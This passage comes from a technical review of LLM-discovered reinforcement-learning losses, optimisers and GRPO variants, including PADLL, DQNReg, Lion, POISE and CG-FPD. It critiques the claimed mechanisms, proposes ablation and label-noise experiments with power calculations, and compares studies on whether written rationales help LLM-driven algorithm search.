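- the advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected

PPO stops pushing an action's probability in the favoured direction once the probability ratio r has moved a fixed distance from 1. The plots showed that the proposed objective instead reduced this push gradually for actions that had gone well, and sooner when the advantage was extreme. For actions that had gone badly, it lowered the probability only up to a point and then pushed it back up, so the agent still tried them occasionally.

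Lu, Kuba and colleagues wrote a formula with the same two features. The agent maximises rA minus a penalty:

penalty = max(0, x − c · tanh(x/c))

When the advantage A is zero or positive, x = (r − 1)A and c = 2. When A is negative, x = A · log(r) and c = 0.6. If an action's probability has doubled (r = 2), the push is 0.79 for A = 1 but 0.28 for A = 4. For A = −1, the push changes direction once the probability has fallen to about 56% of its old value.

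The formula performed as well as the network in tests with ten random seeds per task. This result is much stronger evidence than the correlation for LRML, because the formula should have done worse if the plots had missed something important. Lu, Kuba and colleagues also noticed sharp spikes in the slope near r = 1. Adding the spikes to the formula did not improve performance, so the researchers left them out as probable side effects of the network's design.

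The match shows that the two features together are enough to reproduce the network's performance, but not how much each contributes or why they help. Lu, Kuba and colleagues suggest that the features encourage exploration. The agents' entropy did stay higher than PPO's during training, but higher entropy could accompany better performance without causing it.

Li and colleagues note that DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, also has a neural network as its update rule. A reader can't rewrite such a rule as a short formula or look for a misplaced constant. Researchers have to probe it by changing its inputs and observing how its outputs or the trained agents change. Lu, Kuba and colleagues had limited their network to quantities computed from r and A, partly because more inputs would have made it harder to analyse. A single plot could therefore show the whole learned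 function.

### DQNReg as a cost per step

Co-Reyes and colleagues also started a search from the DQN loss and found a short variant that they called DQNReg. In DQN, the agent estimates a value Q for each action, which is the total future reward it expects. The target Y is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The DQNReg loss is

(Q − Y)² + 0.1 · Q

The first term is the usual DQN loss, and the second favours lower values of Q. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that it helps by preventing overestimation, a known problem with DQN. To check this, they compared the estimates with true values calculated from hand-designed optimal behaviour. DQN often overestimated, while DQNReg's estimates stayed far below the true values.

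"Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" attributes DQNReg's performance to lower value estimates and reports direct measurements of them. Lu and colleagues measured the effect in their explanation of LRML only indirectly. But the DQNReg measurements don't show that lower estimates caused the better performance. Double DQN, an older remedy for overestimation, eventually reached the true values, yet DQNReg matched or beat it on nearly every task, so accurate estimates can't explain DQNReg's advantage.

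Rewriting the formula suggests another explanation:

(Q − Y)² + 0.1 · Q = (Q − (Y − 0.05))² + 0.1 · Y − 0.0025

DQN calculates Y with a separate copy of the network that the current training step doesn't change. The last two terms are therefore constants and don't affect the slope. The rest is the ordinary DQN loss with 0.05 subtracted from every reward, so DQNReg is DQN with a small penalty for each step the agent takes.

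This explains why DQNReg's estimates never reach the true values. If a goal is 20 steps away and gives a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99, the true value at the start is 0.83. The penalties add up to 0.91, so DQNReg's estimate should settle at −0.08.

The penalty could also help by encouraging exploration, which has little to do with overestimation. In several of the test tasks, the agent moves around a grid and gets a reward only when it completes the task. Until then, a penalty per step makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. DQNReg solved some of these tasks where the other methods never earned any reward. Both explanations fit these results and may be partly right.

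The rewritten formula also helps interpret the other top programs from that search. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that these programs shared the form (Q − Y)² + k · Q, with different values of k. Each is DQN with a penalty of k/2 per step, so the search had repeatedly found one familiar idea with different constants.

### Lion's code and the later theory

An optimiser is the rule that turns the slopes of a loss into changes to the weights. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved programs for this purpose, starting from AdamW, and arrived at an optimiser called Lion. Its main steps fit in three lines:

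```
update   = sign(0.9 * momentum + 0.1 * gradient)
momentum = 0.99 * momentum + 0.01 * gradient
weight   = weight - lr * (update + decay * weight)
```

The momentum is a running average of past slopes. Because Lion uses only the sign of the combined slope, the `update` term is the same size for every weight. The `decay` term pulls each weight towards zero.

The evolved program was longer, and about 70% of the statements in programs late in the search had no effect on the output. Chen and colleagues removed these statements automatically. They also removed two functions that did affect the output, after checking that quality didn't drop without them. Readers of the final code therefore don't have to wonder whether those functions matter, whereas readers of GPT-4's losses do have to wonder about the quantile calculations.

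One simplification changed the optimiser slightly. The evolved program updated its momentum in two steps, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues rounded these to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, but the exact product is 0.997. The evolved program therefore averaged slopes over about 330 steps, while Lion averages them over 100. This doesn't affect Lion's reported results, which come from the simplified version.

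Chen and colleagues suggested that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, which makes the model less likely to fit its training data too closely. In one image classification test, the model trained with Lion had a higher training error than the one trained with AdamW but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. If their account is right, Lion should help less when training already includes strong random changes to the images, which also prevent overfitting. Lion's advantage shrank from 1.96 to 0.65 points for the larger of two image models but hardly changed for the smaller one, from 0.58 to 0.57.

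Like the search that produced Lion, a later search found an optimiser with sign-based updates, and *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) calls this "convergent evidence" that they work. Unlike Lion, the second optimiser keeps some of the adaptive terms of the Adam family, and the search scored it on runs of only 500 steps. A search can find sign-based updates only if its designers make them possible. Hand-designed optimisers had used such updates before Lion, so the agreement between the two searches may partly reflect what the designers already knew.

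Lion's code was public before researchers had a good theory of what it does. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) credits a 2024 paper by Lizhang Chen and others with showing that Lion minimises the loss while keeping the size of every weight at or below 1/λ, where λ is the constant called `decay` in the code.

Part of this result follows from the last line of the code. The `update` term is never larger than 1. When a weight reaches 1/λ, the decay term equals 1 and cancels even the largest outward update. With small steps, a weight that starts within this limit stays within it. The evolved program had a decay of 0.4602, which gives a limit of about 2.2.

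It is harder to see from the code that training ends at a good solution within the limit. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches points where, for each weight, either the slope of the loss is zero or the weight is at the limit and the loss would fall further only if the weight could go beyond it. The loss need not fall at every step, so *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) defines another quantity, which combines the loss with the momentum and keeps falling when steps are very small. The proof covers a family of optimisers related to Lion, so the theory is not just an explanation fitted to one successful program.

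These proofs describe where Lion's weights end up, but they don't explain why those weights gave better results on new images, which is the question Chen and colleagues raised. They also don't explain why Lion's advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets. The idea that noise from the sign operation helps is still a hypothesis, even though the code is only a few lines long and researchers have proved that it converges.

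## Testing whether the named mechanism causes the gain

Finding out what causes a gain such as Lion's requires an ablation, which means training again with the suspected mechanism removed or altered and everything else unchanged.

PADLL is a good loss to test because its rationale can be checked against the data. The loss gives half weight to pairs with a negative ρ on the grounds that they "could be outliers or errors". Its lead of 0.053 over DPO also needs confirming.

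### Five tests in order of cost

| Test | For PADLL | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | Give all pairs the same weight | The rest of the loss produces the gain |
| Replace it with an inert one of equal size | Halve the weight of random pairs | Any uneven weighting would do |
| Match the effective β and learning rate | Tune DPO until it drifts as far from the reference model | The change only loosens the hold on the model |
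| Vary its strength | Discounts of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | The gain was luck |
| Change the conditions | Add wrong labels to the data | The component helps, but for another reason |

Removing the discount from PADLL leaves 0.9 times DPO's loss, which trains almost exactly like DPO under AdamW. Comparing PADLL with DPO therefore tests the effect of the discount. The search by Lu and colleagues already includes this comparison, but with only one run per loss.

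Losses with several terms need more care. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a careful procedure for a hand-designed loss with three weighted terms. Every run shares the same starting model, random seeds, data sampling, learning-rate schedule and 2,400 updates. After deleting a term, the researchers rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. This keeps the size of the loss constant but increases the weight of the other terms. The weights start at 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, so deleting the largest term would raise the last weight to 0.875. A lower score could then come from the missing term or from the much larger weight on another.

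Removing one term at a time can also hide what a term does. *LLM-Codec* (2026) added two loss terms to a system that turns speech into tokens, to make the tokens easier for a language model to predict. Perplexity, which is lower when prediction is easier, fell from 159,768 to 4,617 with both terms, to 4,631 with only one of them, and to 4,616 with only the other. A researcher who removed each term in turn from the full loss would see almost no change in perplexity and might conclude that neither was useful.

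The opposite happened in *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (2026). Removing just one of two loss terms, whichever it was, lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 67.0% to 58.9%, the same result as skipping the whole training phase that uses them. Adding the two drops would attribute to the terms twice the gain from the whole phase. Training with all four combinations (both terms, each term alone, and neither) avoids both mistakes.

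Researchers can easily forget to test the combination with neither term. In *LLM-Codec*, the quality of the reconstructed speech improved by about 5% whether the system had one term or both, and the researchers attribute this to the new training procedure that all the versions shared. Perplexity showed the same pattern, but they attribute that improvement to the terms. Both explanations may be right, since they designed the terms to lower perplexity. But their baseline is the original system, and only a system retrained with neither term could separate the effect of the terms from that of the training procedure.

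Replacing a mechanism with an inert substitute tests something different from removing it. *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* describes a system that selects pieces of a long text for a language model. When the researchers passed on the same number of pieces, chosen at random, exact answers fell by 8.1 points, so the choice of pieces mattered, not just their number. GPT-4's "decaying weights" were an accidental version of this control for preference losses, but their two weights differed by only about 11%, while PADLL's differ by a factor of two.

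Matching the settings guards against treating a familiar change as new, as with the temperature loss that turned out to be DPO with half the β. With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, PADLL's factor of 0.9 would also act as a 10% cut in the learning rate. The baseline should get as much tuning as the new loss.

If a discount of 50% helps, 25% should help a little, and a large enough discount should do damage because the loss leaves out too many pairs. Scores that jump up and down from one setting to the next look more like noise. Varying the strength is also the only fair test for a component that was too weak to have an effect, such as GPT-4's margin of 0.1. A margin of 20 would test the idea properly, because it becomes 1 after multiplication by β and makes the starting slope 46% steeper.

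None of these tests shows whether the rationale gives the right reason for the gain. PADLL's discount could pass them all and still help for a reason unrelated to labelling errors. To test the stated reason, the experimenter needs conditions in which it predicts a larger or smaller gain than other explanations do.

### The label-noise test for PADLL

Before training, swap the preferred and rejected answers in 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs, chosen at random. Then train a model on each version of the data with each of these losses:

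| Loss | Weight if ρ ≥ 0 | Weight if ρ < 0 | Expected result if the rationale is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.9 | 0.9 | Gets worse as noise grows |
| PADLL | 0.9 | 0.45 | Gets worse more slowly |
| Random half-weights | PADLL's weights, shuffled | PADLL's weights, shuffled | Same as DPO |
| Reversed | 0.45 | 0.9 | Gets worse fastest |

The gap between PADLL and DPO should therefore grow with the noise. The shuffle has to cover the whole batch of 128 pairs, because each chip processes only two pairs at a time, and shuffling the two weights on a chip leaves them in place half the time.

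A short calculation shows what the weights do. Suppose the model treats a group of similar questions alike, so correctly labelled pairs have some value ρ and the swapped ones have −ρ. If a share q of the labels is correct, the pushes from the two kinds of pair balance at

ρ = (1/β) · log( (w_correct · q) / (w_swapped · (1 − q)) )

where the w's are the weights that the loss gives to each kind. With β = 0.05, the balance points are:

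| Wrong labels | DPO or random half-weights | PADLL | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.9 | 57.8 | 30.1 |
| 20% | 27.7 | 41.6 | 13.9 |
| 30% | 16.9 | 30.8 | 3.1 |

Wrong labels weaken the preferences a model learns with DPO, and PADLL restores part of their strength. It adds (log 2)/β, or about 13.9, at every noise level. This is a third of DPO's preference strength at 10% noise and four-fifths of it at 30%. With the weights reversed and 30% noise, the model would end up with almost no preference.

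The table is also consistent with a rival explanation, because a smaller β moves the balance point outwards too. At 20% noise, DPO with β = 0.033 would balance at 41.6, the same point as PADLL. The experiment therefore needs one more arm, DPO with a smaller β. Training lasts only roughly 110 steps (two passes over about 7,000 pairs in batches of 128), so the models may stop well before they reach these balance points. It would be safer to choose the β that gives the same average ρ as PADLL at the end of training than to match the balance points. If this version of DPO does as well as PADLL at every noise level, then PADLL's discount is an indirect way to lower β.

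A single training run is enough to test one part of the rationale, before any benchmark score comes in. The experimenter knows which pairs have swapped labels and can record how often ρ is negative for those pairs and for the others. Suppose 20% of the pairs are swapped and, at some point in training, ρ is negative for 70% of them and 20% of the others. PADLL then cuts the swapped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to about 15%. Even if ρ were negative for every swapped pair and no others, their share would still be 11%. If ρ is negative equally often in both groups, the discount can't be filtering out errors.

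The discount also takes effect late, because every ρ is zero at the start. The model learns from the swapped pairs at full weight until it has learned enough from the other pairs to contradict them.

Stopping at 30% swapped labels makes sense because PADLL gives more weight to labels that agree with the model's current preferences, whether or not those preferences are correct. If the model already prefers the wrong answers for some group of questions, the correctly labelled pairs in that group have half the weight of the others. They can correct the model only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. Errors in the original labels also count, so if more than about 8% of those labels are wrong, swapping 30% brings the total share of wrong labels above one-third. The gap between PADLL and DPO might then shrink again at the last level.

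Random swaps are the easiest kind of error to detect, because many of them reverse an obvious preference. Real raters probably disagree most about answers of similar quality, where ρ gives little indication of which label is wrong. If PADLL doesn't help with random swaps, that is strong evidence against its rationale. If it does help, the discount can protect against errors, but it may not have done so in the original search. A follow-up test could instead remove pairs with doubtful labels and check whether PADLL's lead over DPO disappears.

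### How many runs it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two losses at the usual 5% level, each loss needs about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (SD / difference)²

runs, where SD is the standard deviation of a single run's score. With the rough noise estimate of 0.08 and a difference of 0.05, this comes to 40. At DiscoPOP's training cost, each run takes 4 A100-hours.

| SD of one run | True difference | Runs per loss | A100-hours per loss |
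|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 123 | 492 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 10 | 40 |

The whole DiscoPOP search took around 400 A100-hours. Confirming one small gain it found, PADLL's 0.05 advantage over DPO on the original data, would take nearly as much, at 320 A100-hours.

Running each of the four losses 40 times at each of the four noise levels would take 2,560 A100-hours. But detecting a difference of 0.05 at every level is unnecessary, because the rationale predicts a trend. If the gap grows by 0.20 between 0 and 30% noise, five runs per combination of loss and noise level are enough to detect the trend by fitting a straight line to the four gaps. That is 80 runs, or 320 A100-hours, plus another 80 A100-hours for the arm with a smaller β. If the gap grows by only 0.05, each combination needs 72 runs, and the experiment is hardly worth the money. These figures assume that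 wrong labels don't make the scores noisier, but they might.

An experimenter can reduce some of the noise without new training by repeating the sampling and grading of answers. If sampling and grading account for half the variance, testing each model four times reduces the 40 runs to 25. Using the same seeds and the same swapped pairs for every loss should also help.

The film review task is a sensible place to start because it uses a small GPT-2 model. A run takes half as many A100-hours as one with the larger chat model, and a sentiment classifier scores the results, which avoids the noise in GPT-4's grading. The classifier's scores also give a rough estimate of how many labels were wrong to begin with. A positive result might not hold for the chat model.

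### POISE and the 64 variants of GRPO

Xia and colleagues call their system POISE. It searches for better versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this study. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer from its reward r:

A = (r − μ) / σ

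Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

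Gemini 3 Pro proposed 63 variants, and each was used to train a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model. Before a full run, POISE checks that the code matches the proposal and sends mismatches back for correction. Gemini then uses its stored reflections as evidence for later proposals. The best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. Of the 30 competition problems in AIME25, the number that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%).

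A check like this might well have caught GPT-4's broken label smoothing, but not a known formula under a new name. Xia and colleagues credit much of the progress to "analytic-variance scaling", which first appeared in a variant called AV-GRPO. It replaces σ with

√(mean of r² − μ²)

AV-GRPO's divisor is the standard deviation written another way, so it equals the σ that GRPO already uses. The printed formulas differ only in how they avoid division by zero: GRPO adds a tiny constant, and AV-GRPO sets a minimum. With eight answers scored only as right or wrong, σ is never below 0.33 unless all the rewards are equal, so a small minimum changes nothing.

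The new scaling makes more sense when compared with that of AV-GRPO's parent, BN-GRPO, which divided by a standard deviation over the whole batch and scored 44.2. AV-GRPO went back to scaling by group and scored 50.9, but it also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker incentive to keep the model's choices varied. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects several coordinated changes. The algebra also shows that the scaling can't explain any of AV-GRPO's lead over GRPO unless the minimum is large. A run of plain GRPO with the two other changes would show whether they explain that lead.

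VM-AV-GRPO added validity masking, which changes the advantages. Suppose one answer is correct (reward 1), three are wrong but properly formatted (0), and four have an invalid format (−1). The mean is −0.375, so the three wrong answers get a positive advantage of 0.54. Masking computes the mean from the four valid answers only, which raises it to 0.25 and gives the wrong answers an advantage of −0.58. The reason for masking is therefore sound, but the same variant also introduced smoothed averages, a fixed penalty for invalid answers, an adjustment for length and a controller for entropy, and nobody removed these one at a time to test whether masking caused the gain.

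The smoothing also conflicts with a lesson that Xia and colleagues draw elsewhere. They blame another variant's problems on the equal penalties it gave to all the answers when every one was wrong, which they call "directionless repulsion". VM-AV-GRPO, the best variant in the search, does something very similar because its smoothed mean is above zero even when no answer is correct. With both smoothing constants at 1, for example, eight valid but wrong answers each get an advantage of −0.33 before the adjustment for length.

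The paper proposes three design principles: keep the signals for correctness, format and length separate; normalise rewards only within a suitable subset of answers; and reward short answers only if they are correct. The closest comparisons in the results are these:

| Principle | Comparison | Overall score | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | FA-GRPO → DFR-GRPO | 49.9 → 49.0 | New signal when all answers are wrong |
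| Separate signals | PR-GRPO → CDA-GRPO | 49.4 → 49.0 | New baseline for the rewards |
| Normalise within a subset | AV-GRPO → VM-AV-GRPO | 50.9 → 52.5 | Smoothing, length adjustment, entropy controller |
| Correctness before brevity | CAG-GRPO and DCBE-GRPO | 49.5 and 27.8 | Bonus for short answers, entropy controller |

Separating the signals came with a slightly lower score both times. CAG-GRPO and DCBE-GRPO both apply the brevity principle, with nearly the same formula. CAG-GRPO only penalises correct answers that are longer than average, while DCBE-GRPO also gives a bonus to shorter ones. CAG-GRPO's answers were 15% shorter than GRPO's. DCBE-GRPO's were 33% longer and its score collapsed, so following the principle is not enough. The search included no ablation of any of the three principles, and Xia and colleagues call their interpretations hypotheses.

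It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain in a second run. The five extra AIME25 problems supply 3.3 of the 4.6 points. Even if VM-AV-GRPO's model solved the same eight problems as GRPO's and five more, which is the best case for it, a sign test gives p = 0.06. That test doesn't account for VM-AV-GRPO having been picked as the winner by the same overall score. If all 63 variants were as good as GRPO and single runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, or three AIME problems, we would expect the best variant to score about 52.5 by luck. Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a reader can't tell whether the noise is that large. Running GRPO and VM-AV-GRPO ten times each would test the result better than trying another twenty variants.

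Li and colleagues retrained their champions, and seven of the nine for PPO and DQN scored lower in fresh runs than in the runs used to select them. On MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one champion averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Each run either solved the task or failed completely, and two of the first three had failed.

### CG-FPD and its missing confidence

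Sygkounas and colleagues gave the name CG-FPD to the best algorithm from their search. The abbreviation stands for "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" in the main text but "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation" in the appendix. The two names suggest different mechanisms, so it matters which one the algorithm contains.

CG-FPD learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. At each update, it does the following:

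1. It samples short sequences of actions near those that the agent would choose now.
2. It predicts where each sequence leads.
3. It scores each sequence by predicted reward and by the chance that the episode continues, minus a penalty for inconsistent predictions.
4. It samples again around the best sequences, a technique known as the cross-entropy method.
5. It averages the first actions of the resulting sequences, with more weight for higher scores, and trains the agent to copy the result.

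The description includes no estimate of confidence. The closest thing is the penalty for inconsistency, which doesn't measure how much to trust a prediction. The name in the appendix fits better, although the search prompt explicitly forbade cross-entropy methods.

In their ablation of CG-FPD, Sygkounas and colleagues added a component instead of removing one. The component estimates the long-term reward from the point where a plan ends and gives the plan a limited bonus based on that estimate. The search had banned such value estimates, which most standard algorithms rely on.

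| Task | CG-FPD | With value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 241.2 ± 11.0 | 194.7 ± 7.0 |
| MountainCar | −105.8 ± 10.5 | −122.1 ± 7.3 |
| Reacher | −2.67 ± 0.15 | −3.27 ± 0.11 |

The drop on LunarLander is more than four times the larger standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's score falls from well above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task, to just below it. Sygkounas and colleagues conclude that the lack of long-term estimates doesn't limit CG-FPD and that a learned value biases its planning.

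The result supports only the narrower claim that this value estimate, with these settings, made CG-FPD worse. The researchers had tuned CG-FPD's constants without the estimate and, after adding it, varied only the size of the bonus. Adding the estimate also added a training task. A version that trains the estimate but leaves it out of the planner's score would show whether the extra training or the use of the estimate in the score made CG-FPD worse. The researchers also suggest that the estimate makes training more stable, because the spread between runs fell on all three tasks. With five seeds, a fall as large as the one on LunarLander happens by chance about one time in five.

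None of this shows why CG-FPD works. Finding out would require removing the second round of sampling, shuffling the scores among the sequences, or shortening the plans to a single step. If the gain comes from looking ahead, one-step plans should do clearly worse on tasks like MountainCar, where the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

Confidence does appear in the runner-up, DF-CWP-CP, which estimates how reliable its predictions of the next state, the reward and the end of the episode are. It weights each imagined step by the product of the three estimates, so three estimates of 0.9 give a weight of 0.73. This is meant to stop the agent from exploiting errors in its own model of the environment. Sygkounas and colleagues ran no ablation of DF-CWP-CP and never removed confidence weighting from either algorithm. Setting all the confidences to 1 would remove it, and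 shuffling them between steps would provide an inert replacement. If the weighting helps for the stated reason, it should help most when the model of the environment is poor, for example early in training.

These ablations would have taken little compute. A generation of the search took about 30 hours on four A100 chips and tested at least 24 candidates, so testing one altered algorithm would have taken about 5 A100-hours at most, including all 25 training runs.

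The same is true of the robust losses in RLDiscover. Li and colleagues ran 144 complete searches to compare versions of their search method, or roughly 12,500 GPU-hours at the typical 87 per search. Restoring the squared error in the 16 SAC champions that use a robust loss, and retraining each with three seeds, would take about 90 GPU-hours.

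## Whether written rationales help the search or report the model's reasons

The ablations described so far test what a component of a loss does. Researchers can also ablate the rationales, by having a language model search for algorithms with and without writing them. This tests whether writing a rationale leads to better proposals, but not whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it states the reason that produced the proposal.

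A rationale can faithfully report the model's reasons and still be wrong about the loss. GPT-4 may have added a margin to DPO's loss because margins work in support vector machines, even though the margin did almost nothing. A rationale can also help the search without being faithful or true. PADLL's rationale about outliers could be wrong about the data and unrelated to why GPT-4 chose the weights, but writing it might still have led GPT-4 to the best loss in the log.

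### Searches with and without written ideas

Lu and colleagues ran one such test in their search for image classification losses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. They compared searches with and without the "thought" entries in GPT-4's context. Including the entries made little difference on average over three searches per setting. But the standard prompt tells GPT-4 to write a new thought before every loss. If GPT-4 kept doing so, the test shows only that it didn't need to reread its earlier thoughts, and leaves open whether writing them helped.

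Results for other kinds of algorithm are more favourable. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write rules for bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must fit into as few bins as possible. Their system keeps a population of 20 rules, each with a description of a few sentences, and prompts the model to combine or modify them. The model writes each description before the code. The table shows how many more bins the best rule needed than a theoretical minimum.

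| What the model works with | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 2.92% | 1.25% | 3.53% | 2.57% |
| Descriptions only, turned into code for scoring | 3.72% | 1.66% | 1.00% | 2.13% |
| Reads both, writes a description, then codes it separately | 0.79% | 0.76% | 1.00% | 0.85% |
| Reads and writes both | 0.68% | 0.67% | 0.62% | 0.66% |
| No search, 10,000 separate requests | 2.76% | 1.92% | 2.65% | 2.44% |

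Every run with both descriptions and code beat every run with code only. If the descriptions made no difference, that would happen by chance 1 time in 20, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Descriptions without code helped much less. With only 2,000 requests, the code-only search did about as well as asking GPT-3.5 for 10,000 separate rules.

A second comparison by Liu and colleagues gave a less clear result. It used a simpler search, with one type of prompt instead of five. The rule from the search with descriptions did better than the code-only rule on four of six sets of test problems and worse on two. Both rules did badly when the bins were larger than those used in the search. With 5,000 items and the larger bins, the rule from the search with descriptions used 55% more bins than the minimum, and the code-only rule used 13% more. Best Fit, a simple rule that puts each item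 in the fullest bin with room for it, used 4% more.

*ReEvo* (2024) tests reflections instead of descriptions. A language model compares two programs, writes a short-term reflection on why one did better, and later condenses these reflections into long-term advice. In one task, the programs rated the links between 100 cities for an algorithm that looks for short routes. The average route length was 8.40 with both kinds of reflection, 8.46 without the short-term ones, 8.61 without the long-term ones, and 8.64 when the model wrote separate proposals without a search. When the prompts hid what the problem was about, the first three averages rose to 8.96, 9.05 and 9.32, but the spread between runs was about 0.8, so chance could explain the differences among these three.

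The effect was larger when the model rewrote programs 40 times in a row, each time from its last two. For routes between 50 cities, the average length over all the programs was 6.53 with short-term reflections and 12.08 without them, although the results without them varied widely. These reflections were based on some evidence, since the model was given two programs and told which had scored better.

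Written descriptions have since become common in such systems, sometimes without a test of whether they help. Ding, Wang and Xiang (2025) adopted the format in *EvoVLMA*, which searches for ways to adapt image-recognition models to new tasks. Their ablations vary the starting programs, the language model and the search strategy but keep the descriptions. The paper reports that some of the generated code did not implement its description, a mismatch also found in the DiscoPOP log.

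### A scientific procedure that lost to repeated sampling

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested a much more elaborate procedure with a newer model, GLM-4.7. The task was DNA motif discovery, or finding the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Before each change to its program, the agent had to write a hypothesis and predict a range for the new score. Afterwards it had to compare the prediction with the result and update its notes on what causes good scores. A search using this procedure produced a program called DALE, which scored 0.842 against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

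Smith then investigated whether the procedure was responsible for the results. The preregistered study compared ten versions of the loop, with ten runs of each and 15 scored attempts per run. For comparison, Smith collected 88 single attempts by fresh agents that had neither the procedure nor a history of earlier attempts. The best of 15 such attempts would score 0.846 on average.

| Version of the loop | Score after 15 attempts | Compared with the best of 15 single attempts |
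|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | Better |
| Full, without comparing predictions and results | 0.854 | Better |
| No procedure, but with notes kept on file | 0.850 | Better |
| Full, without notes on causes | 0.849 | No clear difference |
| No procedure | 0.846 | No clear difference |
| Full, without predictions | 0.843 | No clear difference |
| Full, with only a total score as feedback | 0.832 | Worse |
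| No procedure, with only a total score as feedback | 0.811 | Worse |
| Full, with an enforced worksheet | 0.807 | Worse |
| Full procedure | 0.794 | Worse |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the single attempts. Two of the seven had no scientific procedure, so written hypotheses can't be the only reason loops did badly. The full procedure ranked last and used about 111 million tokens per run, 7 to 8 times as many as 15 single attempts. The minimal prompt, which contained only the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt, used 6.9 million tokens per run.

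Smith also collected 114 single attempts using the prompt for the full procedure. They averaged 0.764, compared with 0.780 for single attempts without that prompt. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so there was no evidence that the longer prompt helped on a first attempt either. When Smith used these 114 attempts as the baseline, only the minimal prompt was clearly better than repeated sampling.

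The agents were poor at predicting scores. In the five versions that kept the predictions, the score fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61% of the time. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions did not improve as a run went on.

The minimal prompt lost its lead on a held-out test with 53 proteins, where its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best from the full procedure and 0.876 for the best single attempt. Smith chose these programs by their held-out scores, so they show what each method could achieve, not its typical result. In one run without the procedure, the held-out score fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the search score kept rising. Some of the minimal prompt's lead in the table may therefore come from overfitting to the search benchmark.

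The study has one author, one language model and one main task, and it includes no training objectives. Smith had registered a prediction that removing parts of the procedure would not help, stopped those comparisons when they had no prospect of confirming it, and analysed the opposite pattern afterwards. With ten runs per version, the study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.063 or more. Removing the predictions, the notes on causes or the comparison step raised the score by 0.049 to 0.060, so the results don't identify which part was harmful. Smith also never used the minimal prompt for single attempts, so the lead of the loop that used it could come from the better prompt rather than from the loop itself.

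### What could reconcile the results

These experiments removed different kinds of text. Liu and colleagues removed short descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote just before its code. For a model that does not otherwise reason before answering, such a description may be the only place to work out an idea. Smith removed the prompt's demand for a hypothesis, but GLM-4.7 can reason before it writes code with or without that demand.

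The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues found benefits from written principles with GPT-5-nano. Their principle-first search gave better results in most settings than the usual code-first search, which changes the code and then draws lessons from it. On routes between 500 cities, for example, the evolutionary version of the principle-first search ended 5.9% behind the best method in the comparison, while the code-first search ended 11.3% behind. Both searches produce written ideas, so the comparison shows only the benefit of writing them before the code.

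The amount of text also differed. A description of a few sentences takes few tokens, whereas Smith's agents used most of their tokens to reread their own files. Smith suspects that a model is more likely to continue with an approach when its context is full of it. The systems in *Evolution of Heuristics* and *ReEvo* draw on a population of programs, so one bad lesson affects only part of the search. Ding and colleagues found that searching with a population worked better than repeatedly refining a single algorithm, from all three of their starting algorithms and with fewer tokens. A DiscoPOP search is a single conversation, so GPT-4's false lesson about label smoothing stayed in its context for the rest of the run.

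The number of attempts does not fully explain whether reflections help. *ReEvo*, which allows 100 scored programs per search, suggests that reflections matter less when a search can test many more, because it will find good programs anyway. Consistent with this, *HSEvo* (2024) reports that a version of ReEvo with a cheaper kind of reflection led at a small budget but stopped improving at a larger one. But by this reasoning, reflections should have helped Smith's agents most, since they had only 15 scored attempts.

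Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics points to another factor, which is how much a program's score depends on its idea and how much on the details. They consider idealised searches that find the best candidate on the training problems, and they bound how far that candidate falls short of the best possible one on new problems:

principle-first shortfall ≤ δ + √(I(principle) / 2n)

code-first shortfall ≤ √(I(code) / 2n)

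Here n is the number of training problems, and I measures how much the final choice depends on those particular problems. The constant δ is the most the search can lose by testing one standard program for each principle. All losses lie between 0 and 1.

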